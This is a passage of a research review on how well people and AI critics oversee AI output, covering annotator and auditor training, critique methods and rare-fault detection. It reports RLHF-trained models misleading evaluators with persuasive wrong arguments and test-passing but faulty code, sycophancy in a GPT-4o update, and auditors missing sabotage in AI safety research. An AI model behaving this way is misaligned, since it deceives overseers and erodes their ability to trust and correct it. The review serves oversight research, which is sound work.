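Wen and colleagues tested how well people could judge a model's outputs before and after the model went through RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers had checked the evaluators' skill and given them warm-up examples to practise on, and they paid more for correct decisions.

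For the question task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on ChatbotArena preferences and the other on people's judgments of arguments in this kind of task. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
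|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after RLHF | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly more time on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But the programming result comes from only ten students and is barely significant (p = 0.049).

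The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch because their arguments contradicted themselves less often and evaluators found their invented evidence more convincing. Their programs were also harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the benchmark's.

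### A dispute about the training

The experiment may be weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it could only learn to argue persuasively.

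Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the question task with the general reward, using a newer model and complete passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy was barely better than guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward increased. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up as well as on the missing text.

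Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that cutting long texts is common outside the richest laboratories, and that the reward model lacked information much like real annotators, who don't have time to read long documents. The second point is somewhat persuasive, but annotators with three minutes and a passage can still look something up, which the reward model could not.

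The critique did not repeat the human part of the experiment, so it gives no reason to doubt that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. The critics would also be "somewhat surprised" if the flaws explained most of the effect in programming, where the cuts affected roughly a third of the problems. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. OpenAI, for instance, withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. It remains uncertain how often training on annotators' judgments makes a model misleading when it has the information it needs.

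### Training annotators on yesterday's errors

Students who judged programs often looked first for code that would fail in unusual cases, for example by referring to an item past the end of a list. After RLHF, the model made fewer of these errors, but its programs were barely more likely to be correct.

A course built on a model's known errors could lose its value in the same way. If annotators learn to spot one kind of error, they will prefer outputs without it, and the next model will produce fewer outputs that visibly contain it. This is an improvement if the model has learned to get the answer right. But if it has only learned to avoid the visible signs of the error, most of the remaining errors will be ones that annotators miss, and their training will cover errors that have become rare. The errors users see also change over time, but those annotators see may shift toward the kinds they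 are worst at finding.

An annotator's score on last year's examples could stay high even as they catch a smaller share of the current model's errors. Developers should therefore keep taking new examples from the current model and have experts judge them without a time limit. Developers can use these examples to train and test annotators.

### Months of training for video annotators

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, went much further than a few examples. The team needed detailed, accurate descriptions of about 4,000 short videos to train AI models. Such descriptions are hard to write. For example, when a person facing the camera moves to his left, he moves towards the right of the frame, and both people and models often get this wrong.

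More than 600 people applied, mostly professionals such as filmmakers and game designers. They studied a guide to about 200 visual features and took multiple-choice exams on them. Most professionals scored 80–90% within two or three exams, and the project dropped anyone who had not reached 90% after three attempts at a section. Those who passed received paid training in labelling single features and could question any official answer they disagreed with. The best then studied expert critiques of 100 model captions before writing their own. About 20 people became captioners, and about eight of those became reviewers.

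For each video, a model drafted a caption from the features that annotators had labelled. A captioner wrote a critique of what was wrong or missing and how to fix it, and the model revised the caption. The captioner kept critiquing the revisions until the caption was accurate, and then a reviewer checked it. Captioners could see every correction and appeal against it, and the researchers audited reviewers at random.

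Pay depended on accuracy. A captioner earned $30 for a set of ten videos, plus $5 if every task was at least 90% accurate, and lost up to $15 for poor work. Reviewers earned $15 for a set that was already accurate and up to $35 for one full of errors. This reward for finding errors could tempt a reviewer to invent some, so the appeals and audits are important. A reviewer whose batch had major problems had to redo it, and three such incidents led to suspension. Captioners with persistently low accuracy had to correct their own work or repeat part of the initial training.

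Initial training of the annotators cost more than anything else, including the annotation itself. A new annotator typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy, according to the paper's appendix, although the main text gives one month. Cen and colleagues give this as the main reason they stopped at about 4,000 videos.

### What the video project measured

The project's top annotators rated samples of captions from 1 (almost entirely wrong) to 5 (completely correct):

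| Captions of the project's videos | Overall rating | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| By untrained crowdworkers | 3.2 | 110 words |
| Drafted by a model from expert labels | 3.9 | 395 words |
| After critique, revision and review | 5.0 | 405 words |

Both untrained crowdworkers and trained captioners took about 15 minutes per video. The improvement is large, but a perfect 5.0 on every aspect should raise some doubt. The raters were on the team that produced the captions, so they may have shared its blind spots. The rating shows that the final captions met the project's own standard, but outside experts might apply that standard differently.

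The paper also states that 95% of captions were accurate after one round of critique and revision, and that the other 5% needed a second. But its table gives averages of up to 1.4 rounds, which would be impossible if only 5% of captions needed a second round and none needed a third. The share that needed more than one round was probably higher.

Crowdworkers and captioners differed in selection, training, instructions, tools, pay and review, so the ratings can't show how much the training contributed. Picking the best few per cent of 600 applicants might explain much of the gain. The researchers also did not test the bonuses, promotions or audits separately.

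They did test the second quality check, by training the same model on critiques from before and after the check. They also damaged good critiques in three ways to see how much each kind of fault mattered. The caption score below measures how closely the model's wording matches a reference caption. The last column shows how often the model preferred the corrected caption to the draft; guessing would give 50%.

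| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Correct preferences |
|---|---|---|
| After the second check | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| With the suggested fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| With a needed correction removed | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| With a false point put in | 12.1 | 47.1% |

The second check seems to have helped considerably. Some of that gain may come from the model learning the reviewers' style, since the same reviewers had checked the reference captions. The results for damaged critiques show how much annotators' errors can affect a model trained on them. Adding false points did at least as much harm as leaving out real ones, so a training course that leads annotators to report more problems could make the data worse if many of the extra problems aren't real.

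### Critiques written by AI

In the video project, people critiqued a model's writing. Developers can also have a model write the critique and show it to the annotator, instead of splitting up the task or displaying evidence. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022), in which people who saw AI-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided.

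In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) later tried this with computer code, training models to criticize code that other models had written. These critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless". But the critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so they must have rejected some of the critic's false claims.

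Newer models still make false criticisms. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), 45 scientists compared reviews of 82 research papers. GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human review on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms (60.0% against 48.2%), but its individual criticisms were less often correct. AI reviews also resembled each other much more than human reviews did, so adding a second AI critic may help less than adding a second person.

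### Critiques of critiques

If an annotator can't judge an answer, perhaps they can judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this idea on 32 graduates, most of them full-time annotators. (The lead author, Xueru Wen, is not the Wen of the RLHF experiment.)

In the first experiments, people wrote all the answers and critiques. On high-school mathematics questions, annotators got 66% right alone, 83% after comparing two other people's answers, and 91% after also comparing two critiques of those answers. Part of this gain comes from combining several people's work, but a majority vote of five separate answers reached only 82%. On the other four tasks, comparing critiques beat such a vote by about two to five points.

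The harder test used AI-written answers and critiques, on questions that the AI answered better than the annotators did:

| Task and size of AI model | People alone | AI alone | People with AI answers | Plus AI critiques | Plus critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, large | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
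| English, small | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, large | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the gain came from seeing the AI's answers. Averaged over the four rows, accuracy was 62.1% with the answers, 64.5% with critiques added, and 64.1% with critiques of those critiques added too. With 64 questions per task, a difference of two points could easily be due to chance. The paper's claim that each level makes oversight easier has decent support when people write the critiques, but very little when AI does.

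The choice of questions probably also favoured the method. Xueru Wen and colleagues left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, so its two answers would often have disagreed, and annotators could infer that at least one was wrong. Annotators get no such hint when a model makes the same mistake every time. The difference was large in a separate test of AI critics, where one model chose the right answer 55.5% of the time when it saw one right and one wrong response, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong.

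### False help and unaided checking

Overall accuracy doesn't show how often annotators accept a false criticism, because an annotator who rejects a wrong answer over an error it doesn't contain still counts as correct. *FindTheFlaws* provides wrong solutions with experts' notes on the actual errors, so that researchers can check whether people reject the solutions for the right reason.

Other experiments suggest that AI help often persuades people whether or not it is right. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts relied too much on an AI system's verdict when they saw it with the system's reasoning or confidence. Showing them two opposing verdicts seemed to reduce this overreliance, but they then did no better than without help on questions where the AI had been right.

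Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found something similar when they told participants that a model was right most of the time. Reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

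People may also notice an AI system's error without acting on it. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check an AI judge that rated teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the judge's correct judgments, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They were better at catching errors where the judge reported something that wasn't there (51%) than errors where it left out something that was (40%). Yet they changed their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%).

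All of these results come from people who had the AI's help as they worked, so they can't show how using critiques for months affects annotators' ability to find errors alone. Annotators might improve because they see so many examples, or get worse because they stop looking for errors themselves. A developer could find out by withholding the critique from a random share of tasks with known answers and tracking annotators' accuracy on those tasks over time. If their unaided accuracy falls, annotators will become less likely to catch the errors that the critic misses.

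## Auditors: evidence from peer reviewers and from searches for rare faults

Annotators judge outputs that developers send them, but auditors often have to decide for themselves what to ask an AI system. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), auditors write prompts that might expose a fault, read the system's responses, label each failure by type and severity, and write a report. Unlike a user checking a single answer, an auditor has to judge how the system will behave for other people, and a serious fault may show up in very few of its answers.

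Finding such a fault can take a lot of reading. If a system makes a certain mistake in 1 of every 200 outputs, the number of outputs (n) that an auditor must read for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once is given by:

1 − 0.995ⁿ = 0.95, so n ≈ 598

This assumes that the auditor recognizes the mistake whenever it appears. Auditors also depend on what the developer lets them see, and *AISPA* (2026) notes that limited access to systems often constrains audits. It adds that some scholars think auditors need oversight themselves, because auditing often lacks clear and enforceable standards.

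No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared trained AI auditors with untrained ones. Researchers have mostly tested tools. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* compares the work of 71 student auditors with and without help from AI agents, and *WeAudit* (2025) describes 45 students who used an auditing system over three weeks. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) told auditors the true answer after each audit, but had no comparison group without this feedback. Overall, the auditors were not significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged from honest research.

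The closest evidence on training comes from people who review research papers for journals. Like many auditors, they examine someone else's evidence for a third party that has to make a decision. But journals don't ask them to find one bad paper among hundreds of good ones, so the evidence about rare faults comes mainly from studies of fraudulent emails and visual search.

### Peer reviewers and papers with planted errors

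Schroter, Black and colleagues (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004) ran a randomized trial with 609 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They disguised three published reports of randomized trials and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. All the reviewers received the first paper before any training and found an average of 2.58 of its nine major errors.

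One group then attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise randomized trials. It had help from the Critical Appraisal Skills Programme, whose format the workshop in south-west England also followed. A second group received a self-taught package based on the same material, and a third received nothing. The second paper went out two to three months after the training and the third about six months later. (The abstract says the last test came six months after the training.)

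| Result | Self-taught | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in second paper, of 9 | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Major errors found in third paper, of 9 | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |
| Quality of second review (1 to 5) | 2.85 | 2.72 | 2.56 |
| Recommended rejecting second paper | 92% | 84% | 76% |

On the second paper, the self-taught reviewers found one more major error than the untrained ones (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.37), and those who attended the workshop found 0.83 more (0.47 to 1.19). *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, which would make these gains about 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations. That is a respectable effect for a day's training, but the trained reviewers still missed about two-thirds of the errors.

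Editors rated the self-taught group's reviews 0.29 points higher, less than the 0.4 points that the researchers had decided beforehand would matter to an editor. Yet about four in five reviewers in each trained group expected their reviews to improve.

The trial may overstate how well the self-taught package worked. People who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued (2.11 versus 2.67), and Schroter and colleagues suspect that some people in the self-taught group dropped out because they had never opened the package.

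### Whether the gain lasted

Schroter and colleagues conclude that the benefit was no longer apparent by the third paper, which is true of their adjusted analysis. Trained reviewers found slightly more errors than before, but the gap narrowed because untrained reviewers improved by more. The papers may have differed in difficulty, and the untrained group may have learned from two rounds of reviewing.

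Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) gives a more favourable estimate, apparently from the same third paper. In the one study that counted errors, which had 418 reviewers, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.70, a difference of 0.55 (0.20 to 0.90). The match is an inference, but 418 is also the smallest number of reviewers that *Keep calm and carry on* reports for any of the three *BMJ* papers.

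The two analyses probably disagree because Cochrane's simple difference doesn't account for how many errors each reviewer had found before training. If the trained reviewers who stayed until the end were slightly better from the start, that would explain why only one analysis shows a clear difference. Training may have produced a lasting gain of about half an error, but the trial doesn't establish it.

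Of the ten randomized trials in the Cochrane review, only this one measured how many errors reviewers detected. The others mostly recorded editors' ratings of review quality or how far reviewers agreed with each other. In five small trials with a total of 258 reviewers, training did not clearly change ratings of review quality (−0.15 standard deviations, interval −0.39 to 0.10). Emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist had little or no effect on how completely papers reported their methods (0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, interval −0.02 to 0.06). The interval for the emails is narrow enough to rule out a large benefit, which is true of few of the medical trials.

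In Chauvin et al. (2019), early-career researchers detected more inadequate reporting than journals' usual reviewers did. The early-career researchers had both training and a special checking tool, so the training may explain little of the difference.

### What the reviewers missed

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the error reviewers found most often in all three papers was biased randomization, where the method of assigning patients to treatments favours one group. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed this error, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject the paper. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

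It isn't surprising that reviewers did best on randomization, since it is one of the first things anyone learns to check in a trial. AI auditors may also do best on basic checks. They can fairly easily ask whether a developer tested a model on data it had not been trained on. Judging whether the test resembles the hospital or bank where people will use the model takes knowledge of that workplace, and a general auditing course can't teach much of it.

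Some reviewers may also have stopped looking once they had found enough faults to recommend rejection. That is sensible for someone who only has to recommend a decision, but an auditor whose report will guide repairs has to keep looking, because the developer may fix only the faults in the report.

The trial can't show whether training made reviewers better at telling good papers from bad ones, because every test paper deserved rejection. On the third paper, 91% of self-taught reviewers still recommended rejection, compared with 74% of untrained ones, although their advantage in finding errors had shrunk. Perhaps the package mostly made them harsher. But one fatal error justifies rejection, so they may also have become better at recognizing which errors were fatal. Distinguishing these explanations would have required including some sound papers.

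### Fraudulent emails at a hospital

The *BMJ* reviewers knew they were reading test papers. Employees get no warning before they receive a phishing email, which tries to trick them into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. They come across it among ordinary messages, nearly all of them genuine, and are usually thinking about something else.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. The organization randomly assigned them to five groups of about 3,950 and sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link was taken to training. This was either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or adapted to the email they had clicked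 on. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

An average of 13.8% of the control group clicked across the ten emails, compared with 12.0% of the training groups. The difference of 1.7 points (before rounding) is small compared with the differences between emails. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 31% fell for one about a change in vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

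The effect may be even smaller than 1.7 points. After adjusting for the email, the month and other factors, Ho and colleagues found that training multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.905 (0.863 to 0.950). Applied to the control group's average, this gives:

odds without training: 0.138 / 0.862 = 0.160

odds with training: 0.160 × 0.905 = 0.145, or a click rate of 12.7%

That is a reduction of about one point. Because the sample is large, the effect is very likely both real and small.

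However, the result is weak partly because many people never received the training. These figures cover everyone assigned to it, but only people who clicked saw a training page. The share who had clicked at least once rose from 10% after the first month to 56% after the last. If it rose steadily, about 30% of employees had seen a training page by the time an average later email arrived. The effect on those people could then have been about three times as large, or roughly four to six points.

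### How long people looked at the training

Those who did reach a training page seldom read it.

| Training page | Median time on page | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| General advice | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| General exercise | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| Advice on the email received | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
| Exercise on the email received | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

More than three-quarters of visits lasted less than a minute. People completed 23% of first visits and 24% of later ones, so boredom with repeated training doesn't explain the short visits. Ho and colleagues think employees treat security as secondary to their work. They point out that volunteers in laboratory studies, which have usually found larger benefits, often spent several minutes on the material.

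People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of later clicking on a suspicious link than people who received an exercise but didn't finish it (odds ratio 0.809, interval 0.730 to 0.896). People chose for themselves whether to finish, so this difference doesn't show that the exercise works or that employers should make everyone finish it. Those who finished may have been more conscientious, and conscientious people probably click on fewer suspicious links anyway.

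Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation. If conscientiousness alone explained the result, people who completed a page of advice should also have clicked less, and they didn't (1.059, interval 0.978 to 1.146). The argument has some force, but people had to answer every question to finish an exercise and only had to press a button to finish a page of advice. Finishing an exercise may therefore have been a much better sign that an employee was careful.

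The same problem affects a more alarming finding, that each additional page of advice people completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking later. Only people who keep clicking get the chance to complete several pages. Ho and colleagues adjusted for earlier clicks, but that may not remove all of the difference. A trial that randomly required some people to finish the training would settle both questions. Ho and colleagues cite a similar 2024 study by Lain and colleagues, in which making the training mandatory did not improve its effect. Trained people in that study did no better than people who only received emails warning of consequences for future failures, so a reminder may account for most of the benefit.

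All employees also had to take a security course once a year. Those who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue, which is some evidence against the course. A benefit that never faded would produce the same pattern, but that is unlikely because earlier studies found that scores on security tests fell back within one to five months.

Ho and colleagues counted clicks on simulated attacks but did not measure how often employees ignored or reported genuine messages. As in the *BMJ* trial, some of the improvement could come from general suspicion.

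### Why people miss more when there is less to find

Psychologists study rare faults by asking people to search for a target on a screen, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

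People may miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner. After many images without a target, they learn that "nothing there" is almost always the right answer and give it after inspecting less of the screen. They may also demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, and their eyes may be less drawn to features that a target would have. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted as they searched and attributed most of the misses to that drift.

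The obvious remedies have mostly failed. Making people wait before they answered did not solve the problem, nor did showing them which parts of the screen they had not yet looked at. The effect disappeared when people only had to pick the item that most resembled a target, but it returned when they also had to say whether that item was a target.

An auditor who has read 150 acceptable answers in a row has much the same reason to skim the next one as someone checking X-ray images after a long run of clear ones. The comparison is imperfect, because checking a legal argument, for example, takes reasoning as well as looking.

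### A test with half the items wrong and a job with 1 in 200

Many of the tests described so far contained far more errors than ordinary work does. Half of the recommendations were wrong for the physicians in Pakistan who received flawed advice, as were half of ChatGPT's answers for the students in Estonia. Suppose an auditor takes a test like this with 200 outputs, catches 80% of the wrong ones and flags 20% of the right ones. With the formulas used earlier, d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. The auditor then checks 10,000 outputs at work, of which 1 in 200 is wrong.

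| | Test | Work, same threshold | Work, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 80 of 100 | 40 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Right outputs flagged | 20 of 100 | 1,990 of 9,950 | 199 of 9,950 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 2% | 8% |
| d′ (discrimination) | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| c (response bias) | 0 | 0 | 1.21 |

An auditor who kept the threshold from the test would raise about 50 false alarms for every real error. Few employers would put up with that, and the auditor would soon become more reluctant to flag anything. The last column shows what happens if the auditor flags only 2% of right outputs:

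z(hit rate) = 1.68 + z(0.02) = 1.68 − 2.05 = −0.37, so the hit rate is about 36%

The auditor can still tell right outputs from wrong ones as well as before, but now misses nearly two-thirds of the errors instead of a fifth. If the auditor's attention also drifts, that ability, measured by d′, will fall and the results will be worse.

The stricter threshold need not be a mistake. If a missed error costs R times as much as a false alarm, the threshold with the lowest total cost satisfies:

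c × d′ = ln(199 / R)

The threshold from the test is therefore best only if a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm, and the stricter threshold is best if a miss is about 26 times as bad. An employer who wants auditors to catch most of the rare errors has to accept many false alarms, or find people or methods that are much better at telling errors from correct output.

Training could help an auditor catch more errors either by improving their ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones or by making them more willing to flag any output. Counting only the errors caught would not distinguish the two. A course that raised d′ by 0.3, about as much as the examples did for people learning to recognize GPT-3, would let the auditor catch 24 of the 50 errors with no more false alarms. A reminder that only made the auditor more willing to flag outputs, and so twice as likely to flag right ones,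 would also catch 24 but add 199 false alarms.

Measuring either improvement in ordinary work would be very slow. A study would need about 280 wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 18 to 24 errors caught in every 50. If 1 output in 200 is wrong, each group would have to check roughly 55,000 outputs to encounter that many errors. Random audits like those in the video-captioning project would have the same problem, because most of the work they sampled would contain no errors to miss.

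### Planted targets with feedback

Airports get around this by showing screeners fake threats. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was artificial. The system also records each screener's performance, and those who fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

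Becker and colleagues describe this as a tool for training and monitoring, and leave open whether planted threats also help screeners find real ones. They tested the idea in the laboratory with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among 11 L-like shapes. Each student did 250 ordinary trials without feedback, and 10% of these had a target. Another block added 50 extra trials, which were either scattered among the ordinary ones and all had a target, or were grouped in the middle and half had a target. After each extra trial, the students saw whether there had been a target and where it was.

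Students found more of the ordinary targets in the blocks with extra trials, without more false alarms, and scattering the extra trials worked about as well as grouping them. In an earlier experiment, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that these bursts also increased false alarms. Students in Becker's first experiment had little reason to raise false alarms, because a T is unmistakable once someone looks straight at it. Errors in AI output are often debatable, so planted errors might well lead auditors to flag more good outputs.

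In later experiments, when students looked for both a T and an O, the planted targets helped most with whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking showed that students' eyes went more readily to shapes resembling the planted target, but students did not inspect more items or change their standard for calling something a target. The last experiment suggested that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common, and not from feedback alone.

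Employers can plant only the faults they have thought of. This is a serious limitation for auditors, who are supposed to find faults that nobody has anticipated. Auditors who regularly meet invented citations may become quicker to notice them without getting better at noticing that a model gives worse medical advice to one group of patients. In the simulator experiments in Berlin, people who had met one kind of failure seemed to guard mainly against that kind. Employers should therefore plant many different kinds of fault.

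The number of planted faults matters too. In Becker's first experiment, the 50 scattered trials raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in a job where 1 output in 200 is wrong, an employer would have to plant about 65 errors for every 200 real outputs, which would add about a third to the workload. Reaching 10% would take about 21 planted errors. The experiment doesn't show whether a smaller number would be enough.

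The hospital's simulated phishing emails were also planted faults, but employees received only one a month, which probably did little to make attacks seem common. Every group, including the control group, received them, so the trial tested the training pages and can't show whether the planted emails made anyone more careful. An employer could test that with auditors by varying how many planted errors each one receives, then using a slower second check to compare how many real errors they missed.

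## Help given at the moment of checking

Planted errors help mainly by making faults seem more common. Other scaffolds help people check the particular output in front of them, so they don't have to remember their training or notice when to apply it. Some only make people stop and think. Others give them something to compare the output with, or change the question they have to answer.

### A required step before accepting

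A cognitive forcing function is a step that people must complete before they can go on, meant to interrupt a quick, intuitive judgment. Doctors used such steps before AI researchers did, for example in a "diagnostic time-out". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that these steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did.

Later papers describe the required step differently. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that participants had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, describe the step as making one's own prediction before seeing the AI system's. These demands are quite different, since a person can criticize a suggestion without being able to do the task alone. Ghosh and colleagues also report that people often found the most effective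 steps frustrating.

Ghosh and colleagues tested two newer prompts on AI-written plans. Many AI tools now show a step-by-step plan before producing a long document, and a user who spots an error in the plan can keep it out of the draft. The 214 participants checked plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which the draft repeated.

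Everyone first rated how ready the output was. One group then received no prompt. A second group had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. A third had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A fourth answered both prompts. Everyone then wrote feedback, which the researchers checked against the planted errors.

Over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, and only the difference between these two was significant (p = 0.008). The prompts did not significantly change under-reliance. The paper concludes that the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance the most, but this comparison doesn't show that it was better than no prompt.

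A second analysis, which accounted for each person doing several tasks, appears to have counted wrong answers as right ones. It ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw results, and it makes the tasks with errors look easier than the tasks without, although participants did worse on them. Taken at face value, it shows that the assumptions prompt more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). If the answers were miscounted, the prompt instead more than halved the odds of a wrong verdict, and this result is the paper's best evidence that the prompt works.

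Dropouts are another reason for caution. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, so the groups should have started at about the same size. But only 45 people finished with the assumptions prompt, compared with 60 without a prompt. If the least patient quarter of the assumptions group left, the group's results would look better even if the prompt had no effect. The prompts are not an obvious reason for leaving, though, because 59 people finished in the group that received both.

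The researchers measured workload instead of time, and overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Whether the person or the AI answers first

Requiring people to answer first gives them their own answer to compare with the AI's. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Columbia's report that physicians defer more to advice they see early is based on this study. The public judged whether 12 skin marks were melanomas or harmless moles, with an AI system that was right about ten of them. The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible skin diseases for each of 12 images, with a system that was right about 79% of the time.

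One group decided alone and then again with the AI's suggestion. The other group decided with the suggestion and then reconsidered with it hidden. Everyone made two decisions per image, so the extra effort of deciding twice can't explain the difference between the groups.

When the AI was wrong, both the public and the physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. According to Columbia DBMI, physicians deferred especially strongly when the suggestion they saw first came with an explanation written by a language model.

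Columbia also describes clinical expertise as a "firewall", because the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. But their accuracy had little room to fall, since their first diagnosis without AI was right only 11.5% of the time. The public started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. Medical students did the same task as the physicians and deferred more to wrong advice, which is better evidence that experience helps.

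The physicians seem to have lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, compared with 79% for the AI, although they more often had the right disease somewhere among their three diagnoses. A scaffold that only made these physicians more sceptical could therefore have led them to make fewer correct diagnoses.

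Answering first also takes as long as doing the task without AI, which removes much of the reason for using it. This may be acceptable for a diagnosis, but few people would do it for each of 40 chatbot answers a day.

### Explanations make people more willing to accept

An explanation should help people spot a wrong answer if flaws in the explanation are easier to see than flaws in the answer alone. The dermatology experiment tested four ways of presenting the AI's diagnosis to the public. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with participants' judgments without AI.

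| Shown with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| A heat map of the relevant areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| A written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Presentations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as would be expected if explanations only made people more willing to accept the AI's diagnosis.

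The written explanation still produced the highest accuracy overall, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the confidence score alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for more and less accurate systems, the AI's accuracy (p) at which the two presentations would do equally well is:

4.8p = 6.5(1 − p), so p ≈ 0.58

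Above 58%, people would do better on average with the written explanation, even though they would catch fewer of the AI's errors. An employer who cares mainly about average accuracy might reasonably choose differently from one who needs people to catch rare, dangerous mistakes.

Clinicians show a similar pattern. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help them recognize the bias.

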